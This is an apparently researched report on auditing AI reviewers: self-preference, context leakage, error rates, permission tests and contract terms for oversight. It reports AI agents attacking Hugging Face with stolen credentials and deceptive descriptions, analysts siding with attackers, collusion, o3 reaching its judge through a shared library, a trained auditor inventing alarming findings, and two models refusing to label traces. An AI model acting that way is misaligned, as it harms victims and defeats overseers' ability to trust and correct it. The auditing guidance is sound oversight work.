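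The same arithmetic applies to ordinary review. When a generator improves and its judge doesn't, fewer of the judge's rejections are justified, and dealing with the unjustified ones can take more effort than catching the remaining errors is worth. This is one way review can stop being worthwhile, as Anthropic's evaluator did on tasks the newer model handled well alone.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested can't feasibly catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, because catching more cases also produces more false alarms for people to sort through. But they think the auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. A developer can correct an overall estimate for the auditor's known error rates, but not an individual verdict.

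An outside reviewer can add false alarms if it lacks information the generator has. The outside models in Song's experiment reported 1,995 faults that matched no planted error. A keyword search suggested that 187 of these reflected the reviewer's own assumptions, including 136 claims that some feature or tool didn't exist. A contract reviewer that had never seen the phrase "end of month" could likewise reject a correct summary.

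### Does greater ability make a judge more independent?

A company may not be able to make up for a reviewer's lack of independence by upgrading to a more capable model. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater ability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. Lu and colleagues similarly found that stronger models more often accepted their own wrong answers. Hall and Thompson call it an open question whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company, and their work on it has not yet produced a result. Choosing the most capable model from another company isn't a complete solution either, because more accurate models from different companies tend to make more similar mistakes.

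A model's general ability is also only a rough guide to its ability as a judge. Hall and Thompson wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors too, but both refused to label the traces when given the prompt METR used.

Training can make a small model better at auditing other models. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and discover hidden behaviours that the researchers had planted in their instructions. The trained model matched the much larger Opus 4.6 on their combined measure of auditing. The first attempts failed because the auditor learned from its rewards to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and they added models without planted behaviours. Without those models, the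 auditor raised too many false alarms.

This weakens the assumption that an outside judge has to be a weak one. A company might train a small outside model on its past contracts and get a reviewer that is fairly able and fairly independent. The training data would have to include plenty of correct summaries.

### METR's reliance on AI analysts

In August 2026, investigators had to accept a judge of doubtful independence because they could not have finished the work otherwise. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 traces, many millions of tokens long. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares the amount of text to 10,000 novels.

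The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on that model, and nearly all the others on an internal OpenAI model. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were themselves hard to check.

Some of the agents' mistakes were failures of ability. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another described nonexistent differences between two datasets.

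Other mistakes look more like a lack of independence. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose trace they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had given the change an innocent description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

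METR also couldn't rule out that the analysts had lied, though it noticed no specific instance of lying. GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity during the incident, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more of it.

We can't attribute all of this to the shared model. A model from another company might also adopt the viewpoint expressed in a trace after reading millions of tokens of it, and better prompts partly reduced the problems. But the second analyst's reply illustrates what a company risks when it asks another copy of the same model to settle a doubt about the first.

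The investigators had some evidence that didn't depend on the analysts' opinions. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the actions that produced them, to estimate how much activity their data covered. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which the investigators used to test their reconstructed timeline.

Albergotti takes the episode as evidence that people can't rely on AI to keep other AI in check. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but also that a similar investigation in the time available would have been completely infeasible without AI. If nobody would otherwise read the traces, an able judge with poor independence can be worth having, as long as people know which conclusions depend on it.

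### An experiment that would separate ability from independence

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to vary the generator, the judge and the context separately, on outputs they know to be right or wrong. Song calls for this kind of design. The VeriMap audit varied the generator and the judge, but it used only small models and gave every judge a fresh context.

Suppose the researchers choose four models, two strong and two weak, each from a different family. They collect 300 outputs from each model, half of them wrong, and the mistakes should be natural rather than planted. All four models then judge every output twice, once seeing only the task and the output and once seeing the whole conversation that produced it, with the same instructions and tools each time. This requires 4 × 300 × 4 × 2 = 9,600 verdicts, fewer than a tenth of the number in VeriMap. Establishing whether each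 of the 1,200 outputs is correct would take the most work, though hidden tests could do this for code.

For the wrong outputs, the researchers could model the chance of acceptance $p$ as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = L + G + H + S + C,$$

where $L$, $G$ and $H$ stand for the judge's leniency, the plausibility of the generator's errors and the difficulty of the particular error, as in the VeriMap analysis. $S$ applies only when the judge and generator are the same model, and $C$ applies only when the judge sees the conversation. A further term could show whether seeing the conversation does more harm when it is the judge's own. If the judges differ in $L$ by more than the size of $S$, a change of ability matters more than a change of model.

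The researchers would have to analyse the correct outputs in the same way, because a judge can seem capable just by rejecting more outputs, correct or not. Song ran into this problem when repeating the two-review comparison on data from ReaLMistake. Mixing models caught more errors in one generator's answers and fewer in another's. False alarms also rose in the first case and fell in the second.

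A simplified result with one strong and one weak model might look like this, with invented figures for the share of wrong outputs that each judge accepts:

| | Strong model's errors | Weak model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | 45% | 20% |
| Weak judge | 60% | 75% |

Here the strong model judges even its own errors better than the weak model does, so a company choosing between the two should have the strong model review its own work. If the 45% were 65%, the weak model would be the better reviewer. The experiment should also compare pairs of reviews at equal cost: two by the insider, two by the strongest outsider, and one by each. It should cover several kinds of work, since the best reviewer for code in Song's experiment was not the best for tutorials.

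## How to audit an in-house, vendor or consultant-built system

An auditor has to look at particular runs, because one system can produce both independent and dependent verdicts. The procedure below starts with records, which take fairly little work to read, then moves to experiments.

The closest published procedure is in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026). It grades an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The same scales apply when the auditor is an AI agent, so they also suit a judge. However, the procedure doesn't test whether the judge's verdicts change anything, and the paper's detection rates are calculated from assumed values, so several of the tests below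 come from other sources.

| Step | Evidence to collect | Result that counts as failure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every verdict | Traces of real runs | An approved output has no completed review behind it | Published audit methods |
| 2. Place a marker in the generator's notes | The judge's full input | The marker reaches the judge | New proposal, adapted from a security test |
| 3. Test permissions | Attempts to make changes with the generator's account | Any change to tests, criteria, verdicts or logs succeeds | New proposal, adapted from separation of duties |
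| 4. Measure errors | Verdicts on correct outputs, natural errors and planted errors | Either error rate exceeds a limit chosen beforehand | Published studies |
| 5. Change the context, then the model | Verdicts on the same outputs in each setting | The judge accepts clearly more wrong outputs than a fresh session or another model does | Published experiments, in a new combination |
| 6. Remove the judge, then reverse its verdicts | Final outputs in a test copy | Nothing changes, or a rejected output goes through | Removal from a published study; reversal is a new proposal |

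### List every verdict from the traces

The auditor takes a random sample of finished outputs, adds any known failures, and works back through each trace to every verdict that affected the result. For each verdict, the auditor records:

- the model version that answered, or the program and its version
- everything the judge received
- the evidence it opened, including the tool's original output
- who wrote the criteria and when they last changed
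- what the generator and the judge have permission to change
- whether a rejection stops the output, and who can overrule it

Diagrams leave out most of this. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that logs often omit retries, fallbacks and approvals. Suppose the contract reviewer rejected a summary twice and approved it on the third attempt. If the trace contains only the approval, the auditor can't see that the extractor kept rewording the same wrong deadline until the reviewer approved the summary.

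Song's check of 900 review records found other problems. The files recorded which model the software had requested, but not which version had responded. In several runs, all 30 files had the same timestamp. Fourteen calls had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable text, and the scoring had counted each as a review that found no faults.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) counted empty reviews as acceptances, and a provider's usage limit initially left 29% of one reviewer's reviews empty. At run time, the same rule would approve unreviewed output. The auditor should therefore look first for approvals that followed a failed call.

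A model can help read the traces, but the auditor should record which model was used and check a sample of its findings by hand. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI gather evidence but require a named person to issue the opinion.

### Look for the generator's reasoning in the judge's input

In a test run, the auditor adds a meaningless code, such as QZ-4817, to the extractor's notes, along with an invented fact irrelevant to payment, such as that the supplier used to post its invoices in green envelopes. The auditor then searches the complete text that the reviewer received. The code will be there if the software copied the notes. If the software passed on a summary instead, the code will probably be missing, but the invented fact may remain.

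*AgentSecBench* (2026) uses a similar test in security research. It places a secret marker in data that an agent has no permission to see, leaves the marker out of a paired control, and checks whether the agent's answer reveals it. For a judge, it is better to search the input than the answer, because the judge can read a note and never mention it. An auditor who has access only to the answers can prove a leak if the planted marker appears in a verdict, but can't rule one out if it doesn't.

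About 20 runs should be enough to find a routine leak if they include long contracts and rejected first drafts. Some software passes on notes only when a conversation becomes too long or the generator has to try again.

The developer can repair a leak by restricting what the judge receives. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposed design for checking agents' work, gives each judge the output and the matching part of the specification, but never a transcript. A quotation and page number from the contract aren't leaks if the extractor includes them in its summary, but the auditor should make sure that the reviewer looks them up.

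### Test what the generator can change

The system's owner should carry out this test in a test copy while the auditor watches. The owner uses the extractor's account to try to edit an acceptance test, the reviewer's instructions, a recorded verdict and a log entry. Every attempt should fail. The owner then tries the same edits with an account that has permission to make them. If those fail too, the first attempts may have failed only because they used the wrong address.

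A generator can sometimes reach the judge by a route that a list of permissions doesn't show, as OpenAI's o3 did through a shared software library. The owner should also test whether the extractor can reach the judge through any shared folders or libraries, and check whether it can start another agent with wider permissions.

Logs differ in how well they resist changes. Nian and colleagues describe four levels:

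- Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- Nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Each entry is mathematically linked to the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain.
- A digital signature lets an outsider confirm the log without trusting the system that produced it.

In one test, checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to omit them.

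The vendor may be able to edit the logs even if the extractor can't, so Ghanem and Al-Bander give ordinary provider logs only 1 out of 3. Such logs are probably good enough for finding honest mistakes in a company's own system, but weak evidence in a dispute with the vendor that keeps them.

### Measure false acceptances and false rejections

To collect natural errors, the auditor runs the extractor on contracts whose terms people have already identified and keeps the summaries that are wrong. The reviewer should judge these summaries right after the extractor produces them, in the same form as in daily use, because stored examples can hide self-attribution bias.

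Planted errors are easier to produce than real ones, but also easier to catch. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review hardware designs written as code. On the same 42 designs, the models accepted 28 of 504 real bugs made by AI code generators (5.6%) and only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), possibly because a planted bug is a single odd symbol, while a real one sits in code generated to look right. The auditor should report the two rates separately.

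Planted errors are still useful for testing whether the checker catches rare but serious mistakes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in research papers by, for example, changing a number so that it contradicted the results, strengthening a claim, or reversing a statement without changing its supporting text. In a contract summary, the auditor could change 30 days to 60, turn "may charge interest" into "will charge interest", or swap which side pays for a dispute. Deleting the sentence about late fees would test whether the checker notices omissions, which reviewers in Song's experiment rarely caught.

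The answer key also needs checking. Mahmud found that six designs labelled faulty worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. These six made up half of the apparent missed bugs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports the opposite problem, with many rejections counted as false even though the programs really were defective. Someone should re-read every item on which the judge and the key disagree, and some on which they agree, so that corrections to the key don't always favour the judge.

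The test should use the exact instructions the judge uses every day. In that second study, asking six reviewers to explain their verdicts and propose fixes raised their false rejection rate from 10.6% to 16.0%, with little change in false acceptances. In Mahmud's experiment, three models were 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate when asked to reason step by step before the verdict than when asked to give a reason afterward.

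A checker can also correctly reject an output for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of Mahmud's faulty designs as faulty, but identified the actual fault in only 41%. If the contract reviewer rejects a summary that has a wrong date, but does so over a harmless choice of words, the extractor may change the wording and leave the date as it is.

The auditor should then sort the accepted errors by where they began, because stricter instructions for the judge won't help much if it received the wrong task. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of their 95 failed runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invented fact in 16, a garbled handover in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two.

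### Move the same output to another context and another model

Next, the auditor gives the same wrong outputs to the judge twice, once in its normal setting and once in a clean session that contains only the output, the evidence and the criteria. If the judge normally works in the generator's conversation, this repeats Khullar and colleagues' comparison on the company's own work. If the judge already starts in a new session, the comparison can show the effect of any notes it still receives. The auditor then has a different model judge the same outputs in an identical clean session.

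Suppose the contract reviewer accepts 21 of 60 wrong summaries in its normal setting and 18 in a clean session. It accepts four of them only in the normal setting and one only in the clean session. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time, so the auditor can't tell whether the context matters. Suppose also that another vendor's model accepts only nine. It catches 11 errors that the first model accepted in the clean session and accepts two that the first model caught. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

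The second model therefore seems to be the better reviewer, provided that it doesn't reject many more correct summaries. It may be more independent or just more able. To find out which, the auditor could give both models wrong summaries from an unrelated extractor. If the original reviewer catches about as many of these as the second model does, its weakness is probably specific to its own extractor's errors.

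### Remove the judge, then reverse its verdicts

Tanveer's experiment is a good model for the removal test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 competition maths problems once and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged those same solutions, and Gemini had one chance to revise each rejected solution. Because the first attempts were the same for every reviewer, any difference in the final answers came from the review and revision, not from luck in the first attempt.

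| Reviewer | Rejections | Correct final answers | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52 | – |
| The same model | 59 | 58 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28 | 64 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 52 | 0 |

As a reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B changed no answers but doubled the number of tokens used, so a company could remove it and save money. Self-review wasn't significantly better than no review. The same-model reviewer also rejected 18 correct answers. Gemini, the generator, kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong answers, so the reviewer looked fairly harmless mainly because Gemini didn't act on most of these rejections. This is one small experiment with one generator, but a company can easily repeat the method on its own system.

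The sample must include outputs that the auditor knows to be wrong. Otherwise the judge may change nothing because there was nothing to catch.

The reversal test checks whether the reviewer's verdicts can stop a summary. In a test copy of the system that can't pay anyone, the auditor changes some of the reviewer's approvals to rejections. If those summaries still reach the accounts department, the verdicts are only advice. Afoud and Wu require the surrounding software to enforce each verdict, so that the generator can't proceed past a rejection. The auditor should also make a call to the reviewer time out, and check that the summary then waits for a person or another attempt.

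### Fit the audit to the available access

A company auditing its own system can usually carry out all six steps, because none of them requires the model's weights or training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a firm using another company's model typically lacks both but has the logs, prompts and tool calls.

Documents may also make little sense without help from the people who wrote them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors "need access to people, primarily". The engineer who wrote the reviewer's instructions may be able to explain in ten minutes a handover note that nobody documented.

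A customer auditing a vendor's system relies on traces, the terms of the vendor agreement and black-box tests. The agreement should give the customer the full trace of each verdict, notice of changes, and a test connection for submitting a contract and a summary for review. Without that connection, the customer can count the wrong summaries that got through but not those the reviewer stopped.

Public buyers have started to write such terms. The US General Services Administration buys for federal agencies, and its draft *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* counts logs and metadata as government data. The draft excludes purely technical data such as token counts. A buyer should ask for token counts too, because a reviewer that received only 1,500 tokens can't have read all of a 20,000-token contract.

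The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document, provides text that buyers can adapt. A lighter set exists for other systems, but according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, only the high-risk version provides comprehensive audit details. A system that summarises supplier contracts probably isn't high-risk under EU law, so its buyer would have to add audit rights itself. Buyers also have little shared experience to draw on. The US Government Accountability Office found that the agencies it examined weren't yet systematically collecting lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on data rights and testing are effective.

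More testing can replace some kinds of access but not others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits with different resources. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals for estimating unfairness between two groups, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real response. The simulations used small classifiers for both tasks and didn't cover judges, so the results are only suggestive here. Still, a customer can probably estimate a reviewer's error rates by sending it many test contracts, but will struggle to establish from outside whether the vendor's traces are genuine.

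Test contracts should look ordinary and be mixed in with real ones. Krywko reports research by the nonprofit Transluce in which models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effect was small on average, but a file name like "audit_test_07" would needlessly hint to the model, or to a vendor's engineer, that the contract is a test.

If a consultant built the system, the auditor should first find out who wrote the acceptance tests, which the system had to pass before the company paid for it. To avoid depending on the consultant's tests, the company should write some of its own before the work begins and not show them to the consultant.

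The company also needs to decide who will assess the system after the handover. The consultant shouldn't, because of the self-review threat, but once the consultant leaves, the company may have nobody who knows how to change the reviewer's rules. The company should close the consultant's accounts and then repeat the permission test.

Records can also disappear when a contract ends. The GSA's proposed rules would require a contractor to delete government data and custom work at that point, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). A buyer under such terms should collect the traces, instructions and test cases before the contractor deletes them.

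### Questions for a supplier

Each question should ask for something the auditor can inspect.

| Question | Answer that proves nothing | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model gave this verdict? | "We use a leading model from another provider" | The version that answered, recorded for that call |
| What did the reviewer receive? | "It is a separate agent with its own prompt" | The complete input for a summary that the auditor chooses |
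| How did it check the deadline? | "It checks every summary against the contract" | The tool call that opened the contract, with its original result |
| Who can change its criteria? | "Our quality team looks after them" | A dated list of changes, with the people who approved them |
| How often is it wrong? | "It is 98% accurate" | Counts of both kinds of error on this extractor's summaries, and who labelled them |
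| What happens if it rejects a summary or fails to answer? | "There is always a human in the loop" | Traces of blocked summaries, and the share of rejections that people overruled |
| Who earns more when it approves? | "Our incentives are aligned with yours" | The payment terms |

A certificate doesn't settle these questions either. ISO/IEC 42006 is the standard for bodies that audit and certify companies' management of AI. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it covers those bodies' impartiality, but not whether an auditor shares a model with the audited system or whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

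### How to report what nobody could inspect

The audit record marks each criterion "met", "partly met", "failed" or "unknown". "Met" and "failed" require conclusive evidence. "Partly met" means the criterion holds only for some verdicts or conditions, which the record must name. "Unknown" means the auditor couldn't inspect the evidence or the result was inconclusive.

Nian and colleagues use a similar third result for rules that a log can't settle. A single missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to settle, however many events the log contains. For example, traces that don't record whether the reviewer received the amendments can't show whether it checked them.

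When the company decides how far to rely on a judge, it should treat "unknown" separation as no separation. Ghanem and Al-Bander have a similar rule that caps the grade for the relevant scale at 1 if a supplier won't disclose which components two systems share. The record should still distinguish "unknown" from "failed", because a supplier can resolve an unknown by providing evidence but has to change the system to fix a failure.

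The record should also describe what each piece of evidence covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what the auditor left out. They cite a company that kept digital fingerprints of web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of each page. Evidence can be authentic but incomplete in other audits too. For example, a genuine trace of a reviewer approving a contract is weak evidence if the software cut the contract off after 20 pages.

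According to Goyal and colleagues, the outside investigators of OpenAI's agents had to keep to seven agreed questions, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report. Readers need to know such limits to interpret the findings, so an auditor should list each refused request and mark each deletion with its reason. The supplier should have a chance to correct factual errors but no say in the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for audits of leading AI companies.

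### How risk sets the required level

The company should choose its limits before it sees the results, starting from the mistakes it can tolerate after review. Let $q$ be the largest acceptable share of wrong outputs among those the judge approves. As before, $\theta$ is the share of the generator's outputs that are correct and $r$ is the false rejection rate. The highest acceptable false acceptance rate is then

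$$a_{\max} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\theta(1-r)}{1-\theta}.$$

Suppose 90% of the extractor's summaries are correct and the reviewer rejects 4% of the correct ones. If the accounts department pays automatically and the company can tolerate mistakes in 2% of approved summaries, the reviewer can accept at most about 18% of the wrong summaries. If a clerk reads each summary before paying and the company can tolerate mistakes in 5%, the limit rises to about 45%.

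The company should also base the kinds of separation it requires on the risk. For automatic payments, it could reasonably require that the reviewer opens the full contract, that the extractor can't change the reviewer, and that a rejection or a failed review always stops the payment. For summaries that a clerk will check anyway, it might accept one or two unknowns.

UK guidance takes a similar approach. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO)'s *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model* calls for wider testing and monitoring of medium-risk tools such as drafting assistants, and for external audit, full traceability and quarterly recertification where decisions have legal or safety consequences. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) covers both commercial and in-house systems. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team"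 but doesn't specify how independent they must be.

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum grade of 1 on all three scales for low-risk systems and 2 for high-risk ones. These thresholds are provisional because, in their calculations, an internal team with a different model and well-protected records fails the high-risk minimum but catches more faults in the worst case than a setup that just meets it (51.6% against 45.8%). The grades can help a company find a weak point, but it shouldn't choose a reviewer by grade alone.

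### A completed record for the contract system

Suppose a company pays automatically from summaries that a vendor's system has approved. The vendor supplies traces for 200 approved summaries and a test connection to the reviewer, and runs the reversal test itself while the auditor watches. The limits are 18% for false acceptance and 5% for false rejection. With invented results, the record might look like this:

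| Criterion | Finding | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Every approval follows a completed review | Four of 200 followed a review that had timed out | Failed |
| The reviewer has a fresh context | No marker reached it in 16 runs with short contracts; the green envelopes reached it in all four runs with long ones, through a handover note | Partly met |
| The reviewer is a different model | Both agents request the same model, and the traces omit the version that answered | Failed |
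| The verdict uses outside evidence | The reviewer opened the full contract for 171 of 200 summaries and saw only the extractor's quotation for 29 | Partly met |
| The criteria are separate | The same engineers wrote both sets of instructions, and neither mentions amendments | Failed |
| The extractor can't change tests, criteria or logs | The vendor described the permissions but declined to test them | Unknown |
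| False acceptance is within the limit | 21 of 60 natural errors (35%) and 7 of 60 planted errors (12%) | Failed |
| False rejection is within the limit | 12 of 300 correct summaries (4%) | Met |
| A rejection stops the summary | All ten reversed approvals did so, but a timeout leads to approval | Partly met |
| The vendor doesn't control the check alone | It earns a fee for each approval and can change the criteria without consent | Failed |

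The company should stop paying automatically. For now, it could have a clerk read the summaries before it pays, but even that may not be safe enough. The 95% interval for the false acceptance rate runs from about 24% to 48%, so the true rate could be above the 45% limit for summaries that a clerk reads. An audit with only planted errors would have put the rate at 12% and passed the reviewer for automatic payments.

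The vendor can start with the cheapest repairs: making a timeout block the summary, having the software fetch every contract with its amendments, and adding amendments to the reviewer's criteria. If the new error rates are still too high, the company can ask for the other vendor's model, which accepted only nine of the 60 wrong summaries. The company will need a new contract to cover the fee and the right to change the criteria. The permission test remains a condition for returning to automatic payments.

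### When to repeat the audit

An audit describes a system at one moment. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings carry explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They also recommend periodic reviews, with extra ones after major changes or serious incidents. A company doesn't have to repeat every step in each review.

| Change | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model version for the extractor or the reviewer | Error rates, and the comparison of contexts and models |
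| New instructions or criteria, or a new format for the verdict | Marker test and error rates |
| New notes, memory or tools | List of verdicts, marker test and permission test |
| New scanning software or an unfamiliar type of contract | Error rates |
| New accounts, shared folders or managers | Permission test and reversal test |
| A smaller budget for reviews, or a fee that depends on approvals | List of verdicts, error rates and removal test |
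| A wrong payment that passed review | Full reading of that trace, then whichever steps it calls into question |

Some changes happen without notice, for example when a provider updates a model but keeps its name. To detect them, the company could send the reviewer the same 50 contracts and summaries every week and compare the verdicts with earlier weeks' verdicts. This check can't replace the full error test, but a jump from 6 rejections to 15 is a good reason to call the vendor.
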